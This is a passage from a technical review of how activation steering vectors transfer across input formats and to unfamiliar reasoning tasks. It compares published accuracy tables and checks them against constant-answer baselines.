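PLUME normally tests four preferences at once, which adds a difficulty unrelated to the change of domain. Even on the questions used to fit the vectors, applying two together lowered average trait expression by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four vectors on PLUME, most methods produced little or no expression of the traits. Testing one vector at a time is therefore a fairer way to measure transfer. Ideally, the same judge would score both settings, each with an unsteered baseline, and the test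 would include a second vector fitted on summaries.

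## A new input format

A change of input format leaves the judgement alone and alters how the task reaches the model or how the model has to answer. Four such changes are common in steering tests, and film reviews can illustrate all of them:

| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One text to a pair | Two reviews, with a question about the second | Whether the vector still helps when the model must pick out or compare texts |
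| Label words to option letters | "A" or "B" instead of "negative" or "positive" | Whether the vector favours a meaning or only a token |
| Other wording around the text | "Is the critic pleased?" instead of "Sentiment:" | Whether the vector depends on the wording of the fitting prompts |
| Choice to free text | "Describe the critic's verdict" | Whether the effect lasts over many tokens, with no list of answers |

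MRPC, the suite's format test, combines sentence pairs, fixed letters and a new judgement, so a low score is weak evidence about the effect of format. Another, simpler problem is that most of its pairs have the same correct answer.

### Sentence pairs and the constant answer

Li and colleagues report these accuracies on MRPC, in percent:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | LIVE | M²IV | LoRA | ICR |
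|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.4 | 68.2 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 46.0 | – | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 69.4 |

ICR gains 9 points on Llama 2 in this unfamiliar format, but the model still scores about 13 points lower than it would by always answering "Paraphrase". About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases. The share is 68.4% in the standard validation split (279 of 408 pairs) and 66.5% in the test split (1,147 of 1,725). The pairs tested probably come from the test split, because the scores in the table fit a sample of 500 pairs, more than the validation split contains. Always answering "Paraphrase" would then score about 66.5%, give or take a few points for the sampling.

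A model can even make this gain without reading the sentences. If it answers "Paraphrase" on a fraction $p$ of the pairs, chosen at random, and the true share of paraphrases is $s$, its expected accuracy is

$$ps + (1-p)(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.665$, answering "Paraphrase" 33% of the time gives an accuracy of 44.4%, and answering it 60% of the time gives 53.4%. So a stronger preference for one letter could explain the whole gain. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it does. That would require knowing how often the model gave each answer, and how often it was right on paraphrases and on other pairs.

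The ablations on Llama 2 are consistent with a drifting preference. Dropping the penalty on the router's weights lowered MRPC accuracy to 38.0%, although Li and colleagues write that this change has little impact on the near tasks. Fitting ICR without CSQA and PIQA raised MRPC accuracy to 60.4%. This is odd if practice with option letters helps, because CSQA and PIQA are the only fitting tasks that use them. The highest score, 64.0%, came from a version that Li and colleagues consider mismatched and that lost over 20 points on AGNews. All of these scores are below the constant-answer score and, by the equation, correspond to answering "Paraphrase" between 14% and 92% of the time.

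Llama 3.1 scores near the constant-answer score without any of the methods, and mostly stays there when they are applied. Only Qwen's baseline is clearly above the constant-answer score. On Qwen, the three vector methods lower the score by 1.4 to 3.0 points, while ICR raises it by 0.8 points, or four pairs.

Woo and colleagues provide more direct signs of constant answers. Their MRPC results, again in percent, are averages of five runs with each method fitted on MRPC itself:

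| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.9 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Few-shot | 50.7 | 75.0 | 42.7 |
| LoRA | 56.3 | 77.0 | 31.9 |
| SITE | 68.4 (no spread) | 68.9 | 68.4 (no spread) |
| Task vector | 40.9 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
| Function vector | 53.0 | 72.4 | 33.1 |
| I2CL | 59.4 | 64.7 | 56.1 |
| Iterative Vectors | 31.6 (no spread) | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| In-context vector | 66.9 (no spread) | 63.5 | 59.9 |
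| Linear task vector | 49.0 | 68.0 | 56.8 |
| Thought Patching | 64.4 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Attention-Patching | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.9 |

(SITE blends fixed task embeddings into the outputs of attention heads, and Thought Patching edits MLP weights.)

On Llama 3.2, SITE scored 68.4% in all five runs and Iterative Vectors scored 31.6% in all five. These are exactly the shares of the two classes in the validation split, so one method probably made the model call every pair a paraphrase and the other made it call none a paraphrase. Measured by accuracy, SITE improved the model by 1.5 points and Iterative Vectors made it much worse, but both models had stopped distinguishing the pairs. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on paraphrases with the accuracy on other pairs, would give both of them 50%.

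A lack of spread isn't enough to diagnose this. The in-context vector also shows no spread on Llama 3.2, but its 66.9% equals the zero-shot score, so the vector probably changed few or no answers.

On the two smaller models, the only score above the constant answer's 68.4% is Attention-Patching's 68.7%, a difference of about one pair. On Gemma 2 27B, five methods beat the constant answer by 4 to 9 points, so steering can improve paraphrase detection in a model that is good enough. The failures on the smaller models happened without any transfer, so MRPC is poorly suited to measuring how much a new format weakens steering.

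A cleaner pair test would show the model two film reviews and ask for the verdict on the second, using the original label words. A vector that leads the model to answer "positive" whenever there is praise nearby would fail when the two reviews disagree. The next version would ask whether the two verdicts match, which adds a comparison. Both versions need equal numbers of each answer.

### Does the vector follow the letter or the meaning?

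Suppose "A" stands for taboo, "B" for normal and "C" for expected in the fitting prompts, and the resulting vector makes the model choose "C" more often. The vector may make the model judge behaviour as more expected, or it may make the model prefer the third option whatever it stands for. The score would be the same in either case, so distinguishing them requires reassigning the letters.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. They paired contexts that share a setting and a behaviour but have different labels, and averaged the differences in activations just before the answer. This gave three vectors for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. They fixed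 the layer and the strength, then tested each vector under all six ways of assigning the answer letters to the three labels.

They measured two effects of steering on the letters' log-likelihoods. The letter effect is how much steering raises the log-likelihood of the letter that stood for the target label during fitting, relative to the letter that stood for the starting label. The meaning effect is the same comparison using the letters that now stand for those labels. They subtracted the average effect of random vectors of equal length from both measurements.

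| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in fitting) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 3 multiplies the odds of one letter against the other by about 20. The letter effect stayed large and exceeded the meaning effect after every reassignment. In two cases, steering moved the model away from the intended label on average.

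The vectors do seem to encode some meaning. If a vector only raised one letter, lowered another by the same amount and left the third alone, its meaning effect, averaged over the three contrasts, would be zero when two labels swap letters and minus half the letter effect when all three labels change letters. Every measured value is at or above that prediction, and the value for taboo, expected, normal is far above it.

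Gao and colleagues then replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and varied the order of the rows on the screen. The effect carried over to the corresponding identifier regardless of its row, so a vector that favoured "C" also favoured "Z" and "3". A vector can therefore transfer between sets of identifiers without transferring the judgement. The effect appeared mainly in later layers. A component along directions that strongly affect the choice between identifiers produced 96.3% of the effect, though it accounted for only 15.4% of the vector's squared length.

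The results were less uniform on two other datasets. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was stronger overall but not on Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which grades actions as bad, acceptable or good, the meaning effect was stronger. The task may not explain the difference from NormBank, because these vectors were applied at middle layers, while the NormBank vectors were applied about three quarters of the way through the model, where the letter effect is stronger.

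The result mostly shows the risk of fitting a vector on data with a fixed answer key. In Gao and colleagues' fitting prompts, "C" always meant "expected", so nothing in the data separated the letter from its meaning. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters for this reason. In one analysis, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further by presenting each question with its options in both orders and averaging the matched contrasts, which should largely cancel the letter's effect within every question.

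MRPC and CB each assign fixed letters to their labels, so a vector fitted on MRPC could push towards "Entailment" on CB merely because it has the same letter, "A", as the label the vector promotes on MRPC. Label words can cause the same confusion. MR can't reveal this because it uses the same label words as SST-2, but a version of MR with varying letters could.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

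The right answer to a question about opposites may be "B" in a multiple-choice format and a word such as "cold" in an open-ended one. A vector useful for both would have to represent the idea of an opposite separately from the answer format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) looked for such a vector in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The prompts covered seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense, and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 few-shot prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total.

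Function vectors, which sum the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer, depended heavily on the format. For the same concept, the vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice questions. But vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. A function vector for antonyms was therefore more similar to one for plurals in the same format than to one for antonyms in a different format.

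To find heads that respond to the concept, Opiełka and colleagues compared each head's output across all pairs of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same concept, whatever the format. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different ones. The top 20 heads of each kind had none in common in Llama 3.1 70B and at most four in any model.

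For the steering test, a prompt gave three examples of one concept, two examples of English-to-French translation and then a new word. An unsteered model tends to carry on translating, and the vector should bring back the other concept. Given "salty" after a mixture of antonyms and translations, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". This table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

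| Format that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The French function vector encoded the idea of an opposite, but it also encoded French. The multiple-choice vector made the model start to output an option label, although the prompt had no options. The concept vector produced "sweet" every time.

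The concept "salty" makes concept vectors look stronger than they usually are. Across all the concepts, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched but often lost that effect when the formats differed, especially after multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less across formats, and they did very little on zero-shot prompts. They can shift the model toward one of two concepts that the prompt already demonstrates, but implicit in-context learning needs a vector that works without demonstrations.

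The comparison also doesn't strictly hold out a format. Opiełka and colleagues chose both kinds of head using prompts in all three formats, and they report the best strength and number of heads for each model. A stricter test would choose the heads using open-ended questions in two languages and use multiple-choice questions only for the final evaluation. This might lower the performance of concept vectors in particular, because their heads were selected for stability across these three formats.

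### New wording around the same question

Formats can also differ much less than this. For example, "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" have the same answer but word the question differently. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests function vectors on this kind of change, using 12 tasks, eight templates per task and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each vector is the difference between the mean activations on 15 few-shot and 15 zero-shot prompts in one template. Testing each template's vector on the other seven templates gives 56 transfers per task for each model, or 4,032 in total.

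Most of the losses were small. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on plurals, antonyms and past tenses fell by less than 10 points when the template changed. On the two Gemma models, accuracy on plurals was at least 99.8% before the change and at least 99.4% after it. The largest loss on Llama was 17.6 points, for English-to-Spanish translation, which Nadaf attributes to a few templates that produced weak vectors in the first place.

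Two choices make the test fairly easy. Every template names its task with a word like "opposite" or "capital", so the prompt already specifies what to do. Nadaf also reports the best accuracy over all the layers and strengths tried, which inflates scores both within and across templates. The small gap between the two scores is more convincing than either score alone.

Nadaf changed the template, which leaves the answer the same, while Opiełka and colleagues switched to multiple choice, which changes the answer from a word to a letter, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Nadaf also found that the cosine between two templates' vectors barely predicts transfer. Over all tasks, its correlation with transfer accuracy was between −0.20 and 0.13, depending on the model, and it explained at most about one percentage point more of the variance than the task alone. Perpendicular vectors are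 therefore not in themselves evidence of failed transfer, and the evidence for failure in multiple choice is that the vector made the model output a bracket.

#### Added instructions

In 2024, Tan and colleagues had already tested steering under changed prompts on a larger range of behaviours. They used forty datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's persona, such as its stated views and personality. The rest covered sycophancy, truthfulness and risks from AI. They measured the effect of a vector by the margin

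$$m = z_+ - z_-$$

where $z_+$ is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and $z_-$ the logit of the other answer. They averaged the margin over the test questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability of the dataset.

If the average margin is −2.5 at strength −1, −1.7 at 0 and −0.9 at 1, the steerability is 0.8. On a question with these margins, the model ranks the answer without the behaviour higher at all three strengths, so the slope can be positive with no change in accuracy. Steerability is therefore more sensitive than accuracy to small effects, but less informative about which answer the model will give.

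For transfer from prompts of type $A$ to prompts of type $B$, Tan and colleagues divide one slope by another:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

Here $s(v_A, B)$ is the slope on $B$ of the vector fitted on $A$, and the denominator is the slope on $B$ of a vector fitted on $B$. If these slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, the relative steerability is 75%. Dividing by the second slope accounts for test prompts on which no vector works well, but the ratio becomes unstable when that slope is close to zero.

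In some tests, the vector came from plain prompts, and the test prompts included a user instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. In others, the vector came from prompts with one instruction in the system prompt, the standing text before a conversation, and the user gave the opposite instruction in the test prompts. Unlike a new template, such an instruction moves the margin before any steering, so these tests change both the wording and the starting point.

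Steering tended to work well with changed prompts on the same datasets where it worked well with plain ones. This correlation was weaker for Qwen 1.5 14B than for Llama 2 7B, and Qwen's average loss was larger. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other. This fits the later finding on chain-of-thought cues that the test questions mattered more than where the vector came from.

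Transfer was also better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the two kinds of prompt. This similarity can help predict where a vector will work. But Tan and colleagues point out that people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show, and in those cases its starting behaviour may differ most from its behaviour on the fitting prompts.

Tan and colleagues' vectors worked better for one letter than the other, even though the letters were randomised. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter doesn't fix this, because it shifts the margin by a constant and doesn't change the slope. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each letter.

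#### The same numbers in words

Rewriting the input itself can do more damage than rewriting what surrounds it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) uses a made-up task that no model can have seen before. The model reads four integers between −50 and 50 and has to predict four output numbers, which come from a small neural network with random weights. It can learn the rule only from the training examples.

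*Testing Steering Vectors on Near and Far Distribution Shifts* used gradient descent to train a steering vector on this task for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and added it at one layer, only to the prompt's last token. The paper measured success with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average scores zero, and worse predictions score below zero. The paper compared the vector with two fine-tuned copies of the same model. The teacher was trained on 50,000 examples of the task, and the student was trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts.

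| Model | Integers in digits | Same integers in English words |
|---|---|---|
| With steering vector | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Student | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 0.49 |

This test isolates the effect of input format unusually well, because it changes only how the numbers are written, from "12" to "twelve". The rule, the right answers and the way of answering stay the same. On number words, the vector's predictions were worse than a constant guess. The student kept some of its accuracy on them, although it had done no better than the vector on digits.

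The teacher lost 0.43 and the vector lost 0.52, so much of the loss is not due to steering. Spelled-out numbers take more tokens, and fine-tuning on digits evidently doesn't teach a model to treat the two formats the same way. The result still counts against the vector because it retained no accuracy, while the student, which was equally accurate on digits, retained some. This is also an extreme case for steering, because a fixed vector had to convey a numerical function the model didn't already know. A vector that selects a familiar task, such as forming plurals, should handle a change of notation better.

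### From a choice to free text

In free-text tasks, the model has no list of answers to choose from, and the vector can improve or worsen the output at hundreds of positions. Woo and colleagues tested several methods on both kinds of task with the same models. For free text, they fitted each method on 32 examples from the same task they tested it on, so their results compare answer formats without testing transfer.

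The next table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, scored by accuracy. For DailyMail the model summarises news articles, and for CommonGen it writes a sentence that includes certain words. Both use ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text by the longest sequence of words the two share in the same order. Except in the zero-shot row, the free-text scores are averages over five amounts of demonstration text, from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

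| Method | Twelve forced-choice datasets | GSM8K | DailyMail | CommonGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 73.5 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 78.6 | 70.3 | 24.9 | 56.6 |
| In-context vector | 74.5 | 52.3 | 16.9 | 46.1 |
| Linear task vector | 76.6 | 41.5 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Attention-Patching | 80.7 | 70.3 | 22.8 | 55.9 |

The linear task vector raised the model's forced-choice average by 3 points, but it lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points and the CommonGen score by more than half. Nobody could have predicted these losses from the twelve datasets. The method doesn't always cause them, since it left Gemma 2 27B close to its zero-shot scores in free text. The in-context vector did no harm on Llama, mainly because it had little effect on either kind of task.

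For summaries, neither vector method gained even half a point, while demonstrations gained 8 points and Attention-Patching gained 6. Some of those gains may come from style, because ROUGE-L rewards summaries that match the reference in length and phrasing, and a few demonstrations show the model both. A human reader might not find the new summaries any more accurate. The study of writing preferences by Subbiah and colleagues doesn't settle how much a vector loses in free text either, because its vectors came from free text.

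Gao and colleagues examined how existing steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy carry over from multiple choice to free text in two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models graded 918 open-ended responses, and human annotators checked 180 of them. The multiple-choice scores and the written responses sometimes supported different conclusions about whether steering had worked. A vector may raise the logit of a sycophantic option without making the model's written responses more sycophantic.

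Going straight from option letters to paragraphs changes too many things at once to explain a failure. A test on film reviews could add two steps in between, using the same reviews throughout. The model would first choose a letter, then give its verdict in one word without seeing a list of options, then in a sentence, and finally in a paragraph. If the gain disappears when the list is removed, the vector was probably helping the model choose among the listed options. If the gain disappears only at the paragraph, the vector's effect may be fading or building up over many tokens. A judge who sees only the response can decide whether it calls the film good or bad, so accuracy can be compared across all four steps. The judge should also be allowed to answer "neither", because a steered model that rambles has not given a verdict.

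## New kinds of judgement and reasoning

In the four far datasets, the judgement itself changes, whereas it can stay the same when grades, domains or formats change. Even a vector that captures its fitting tasks perfectly may therefore not help at all on these datasets.

### What the far datasets ask

Here is an invented example of each:

- CB asks whether a text commits its author to a claim. In "Ruth didn't know that the bridge had reopened", the author takes it for granted that the bridge has reopened, so the answer is "Entailment". With "think" instead of "know", most readers would answer "Contradiction".
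- COPA asks for a cause or an effect. "The pond froze. What was the cause?" The options are that the temperature dropped and that a duck landed.
- CREAK asks whether a claim about a person, place or thing is true. "Marie Curie could have warmed her tea in a microwave oven" is false, because she died before anyone sold them.
- AI2SciE asks school science questions, such as which tool measures the mass of a rock.

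A dataset can be far because it needs a different decision rule, different facts, or more steps between the facts and the answer. The four datasets combine these demands in different ways:

| Dataset | Decision rule | Knowledge | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | New | Little beyond English | Usually one subtle step |
| COPA | Close to PIQA's choice of the more plausible option | Everyday events | Usually one step |
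| CREAK | New | Facts about particular people, places and things | Often two steps |
| AI2SciE | Same as CSQA's choice of the right option | School science | One or two steps |

A steering vector is most likely to help when a task requires a new rule. If the model can already judge a pair of texts in several ways, a single direction may be enough to make it favour one of those ways. New facts are harder to supply because the same vector is added for every question, so it can't provide a date for one and a melting point for the next. At most, it can make the model use more of the knowledge it has stored. Extra reasoning steps are hardest to add when the answer is a single letter, because the model must then finish the inference in one pass through its layers.

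### Scores on the far sets

Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot | I2CL | LIVE | M²IV | LoRA | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CB | 37.5 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 42.6 | – | 46.4 |
| | COPA | 63.0 | 82.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 | – | 68.0 |
| | CREAK | 51.8 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 51.0 | 54.0 | – | 56.4 |
| | AI2SciE | 34.8 | 45.4 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 35.2 | – | 37.2 |
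| Qwen2.5 7B | CB | 83.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| | COPA | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
| | CREAK | 77.8 | 59.7 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 79.2 |
| | AI2SciE | 90.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CB | 41.1 | 51.4 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| | COPA | 65.0 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| | CREAK | 53.6 | 50.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
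| | AI2SciE | 78.4 | 89.6 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 79.8 | 82.6 |

ICR beats zero-shot in all twelve rows, by about 3 points on average. The three vector methods mostly gain a little on Llama 2. On Qwen they gain on COPA and AI2SciE and lose on CB and CREAK. This would make sense if the vectors mainly helped with familiar formats, since COPA and AI2SciE share templates with two tasks used for fitting. Llama 3.1 doesn't fit this explanation, because its largest losses, 11 to 17 points, are on AI2SciE, although the same methods gained 1 to 2 points on CSQA with nearly the same template.

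The scoring may be partly responsible. The AI2SciE template lists eight allowed letters, but most elementary science questions have only four options. If the model could pick any of the eight letters on every question, a vector that favoured "E" would do little harm on CSQA, where "E" is often right, but a lot on AI2SciE. Counting the answers that chose an option the question didn't have would show whether this happened.

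The few-shot column shows how much ability the zero-shot prompt can leave unused. Llama 2 gained 19 points on COPA from demonstrations that contained no causal questions. The demonstrations did include PIQA items in the same two-option layout, so the model probably learned the answer format rather than how to reason about causes. ICR raised the score by 5 points, about a quarter as much.

Qwen can gain only 8.0 points on COPA and 9.6 on AI2SciE before reaching a perfect score, so ICR's gains of 3.0 and 2.8 points remove 38% and 29% of the errors. On Llama 2, ICR gains more points on COPA but removes only 14% of the errors. The larger Gemma 2 27B has even less room to improve, with zero-shot scores of 98.0% on COPA and 97.8% on AI2SciE measured by Woo and colleagues. On models that score this high, the two datasets can still show that steering does damage, but they can hardly show a benefit.

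Steering can lower scores on these datasets even without a far shift. When Woo and colleagues fitted Iterative Vectors on COPA itself, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 94.0% to 74.7%. Thought Patching, fitted on AI2SciE, lowered the same model's score from 87.0% to 45.7%.

One ablation shows the same intervention helping on near tasks and harming on far ones. Li and colleagues normally apply ICR to the last third of the layers. When they applied it to the middle third of Llama 2's layers instead, the near average rose from 47.5% zero-shot to 56.3%, but the far average fell from 46.8% to 37.3%, a drop that near tests alone would have missed.

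### Always answering "Contradiction"

CB has the largest ICR gain of any far set, 8.9 points on Llama 2, but neither the old score nor the new one is evidence that the model can do the task. The scores of 37.5% and 46.4% correspond to 21 and 26 correct answers out of 56, the size of CB's public validation split. The usual class counts for that split are 28 contradictions, 23 entailments and 5 neutral pairs. Neither Li and colleagues nor Woo and colleagues print these counts, so anyone who reuses the dataset should recount them. If they are right, these are the constant-answer scores:

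| Answer to every item | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 50.0% |
| Entailment | 41.1% |
| Neutral | 8.9% |

Llama 2 with ICR scores lower than a model that always answers "Contradiction". In the results table, Llama 3.1's zero-shot score and Llama 2's few-shot score are both exactly 41.1%. That could be a coincidence, but either model would also get this score by answering "A" every time.

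A shift in label preferences could produce nearly the whole gain. Suppose a model's answers don't depend on the texts, and it answers "Neutral" 22% of the time and splits its other answers evenly between the remaining labels. Its expected accuracy is 37.5%. If it stops answering "Neutral" and still splits its answers evenly, this rises to 45.5%. A vector or router can learn to avoid a rare label without learning to tell whether an author is committed to a claim, although ICR was never fitted on CB and so would avoid that label only by chance.

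The ablations on Llama 2 are consistent with drifting preferences. Without the penalty on the gates, CB accuracy fell to 17.9%, or ten correct answers. A model can score that low only if it often picks the rare label or systematically confuses the common ones. The other ablations also all scored below 50% on CB.

Only Qwen scores clearly above what a constant answer would get, and the vector methods lower its score by 3 to 8 points. ICR's apparent gain on Qwen is doubtful, because 84.6% isn't a possible score on 56 items, either in one run or as an average of three. The nearest possible average is 84.5%, so 84.6% may be a typo, or the test set may have differed.

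CB scores are also unstable without transfer. Woo and colleagues fitted task vectors on CB with Llama 3.2 3B and got an average of 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.1 points over five runs. CB scores therefore need to be broken down by answer and by class, like those for MRPC.

### One letter and many steps

AI2SciE is supposed to test multi-hop reasoning, but the score depends only on which letter has the highest logit. A model can get the right letter by combining two facts, by remembering a similar question, or by eliminating options that sound wrong. Eliminating two wrong options out of four and guessing between the rest gives 50% accuracy on average. Steering can raise the score by making any of these methods slightly more reliable, and the letter doesn't show which one the model used.

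When a model writes out its reasoning, small errors can build up. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, it solves the problem 82% of the time. If steering lowers the rate to 95% per step, this falls to 60%. On a one-step problem, the same steering would lower accuracy by only 3 points.

Most methods for steering free text add the vector at every generated token. Each addition can change the next token, and it changes the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to, so a strength that is harmless for a one-letter answer may disrupt a long calculation.

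Written reasoning also lets a grader check the steps. Two mistakes that cancel out can give the right number, and a steered model can set up a problem correctly but get the last addition wrong. Recording the first wrong step, with and without steering, separates these cases. One could also give the model the first half of a correct solution and have it continue. If steering hurts performance only when the model starts from the beginning, it probably disrupts planning but not arithmetic.

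Success on single-token tasks does not reliably predict success on new kinds of judgement and reasoning. The linear task vector that raised Llama 3.2's average on the twelve datasets lowered its GSM8K score, and ordinary fine-tuning can produce the same pattern. Woo and colleagues found that LoRA raised Gemma 2 27B's classification average from 82.2% to 86.9%, but fitting on 32 GSM8K examples lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy from 79.8% to 58.8%.

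### Redirecting abilities the model already has

A vector of a few thousand numbers seems far too small to hold a new skill, so many researchers think that steering mostly selects among skills the model already has. In a simple example from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model must learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London. Subtracting the codename's activations from London's gives a vector that works well on the test questions when added at the codename in early layers. The vector only has to make the model treat the codename as London, because the weights already store facts such as London's river and population. However, vectors trained for the same task pointed in quite different directions, so they may work in some other way.

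Demonstrations seem to have a similar limit. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 8B examples of a made-up rule that sorted words into ten classes. The model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same word had already appeared in the prompt with its label, because it could then copy the answer. The rule was learnable, since a small GPT-2 model learned it through training. A vector built to imitate the effect of demonstrations won't convey a rule that the demonstrations can't.

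Nadaf supports the redirection view with a correlation between zero-shot and steered accuracy, which ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across models on 12 short word tasks. For example, steering reached 90% accuracy at naming a word's category on the base version of Gemma 2 9B but 8.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The method was the same, so the difference probably comes from what each model could already do.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because steered accuracy includes zero-shot accuracy. Let $z$ be the zero-shot accuracy on a task and $g$ the gain from steering. If the gain has nothing to do with $z$, the correlation between zero-shot and steered accuracy is still

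$$\frac{\sigma_z}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2+\sigma_g^2}}$$

where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of $z$ and $g$ across tasks. When the two are equal, this comes to 0.71, almost the bottom of the reported range. Nadaf also measured steering on the template used for fitting, so the result doesn't directly concern transfer.

A model with a low zero-shot score can also have a lot of ability for steering to redirect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics while keeping the model's weights fixed. The base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 1.2% on one set of problems without steering and 56.8% with it. More likely, the unsteered model failed to write a proper solution in the expected form, since it's implausible that the vectors taught it that much mathematics.

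The strict version of the redirection view is probably false, since on the made-up integer task a trained vector explained 39% of the variation in outputs that no model could have known beforehand. But that vector was trained on thousands of examples of the task. A vector moved to a far task hasn't been trained on any examples of that task, so the view is a good working assumption in that case.

When steering fails on a far task, the model may be unable to do the task, or it may need to be steered differently. Testers can help distinguish these cases by also trying a prompt with demonstrations from the far task and a vector fitted on that task. If either raises the score well above both the zero-shot score and the score from always giving the same answer, the model had an ability that the transferred vector failed to elicit. Otherwise, the test provides little evidence about the transferred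 vector.

Both comparisons are worth running. Woo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 78.0% on COPA with task vectors fitted on COPA, compared with 56.0% zero-shot and 62.2% with demonstrations. The two lower scores alone would suggest that the model barely understands cause and effect.

By this standard, Llama 3.1's poor CREAK result is only tentative evidence against the vectors. Its zero-shot score of 53.6% is close to guessing, but the borrowed demonstrations can't show whether it has learned the facts. Woo and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 79.2% on CREAK zero-shot. Instruction tuning, and perhaps different prompts, could explain that model's higher score, so Llama 3.1 may well have learned enough to do much better.

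### From mathematics to logic and code

A more demanding test is to fit the vector on one subject and have the model write full solutions in another. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) did this in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, using a vector trained on 15,000 mathematics questions.

The usual reinforcement learning method samples several solutions to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. Adding the first half of a reference solution as a hint lets the model reach some correct solutions to learn from, but there are no hints at test time.

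Le and colleagues train one vector to replace the hint. At each training step, the model writes four solutions with the hint and four without it. They adjust the vector so that, given only the plain question, it raises the probability of the hinted solutions relative to the unhinted ones. Then they update the model's weights by reinforcement learning on both versions of the question. At test time, they add the vector at every token. On the training questions, this restored about half of the accuracy the models lost when the hint was removed.

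They scored the model's answers to new questions by pass@8, the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one of eight attempts. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, from turning on the vector in the same trained model. The benchmarks are competition mathematics, LogiQA (logical reasoning questions) and LiveCodeBench-v5 (programming problems).

| Model | Mathematics | LogiQA | LiveCodeBench-v5 |
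|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.78 | +9.12 | +2.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | +4.55 | +7.23 | +3.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.70 | +4.26 | +2.46 |
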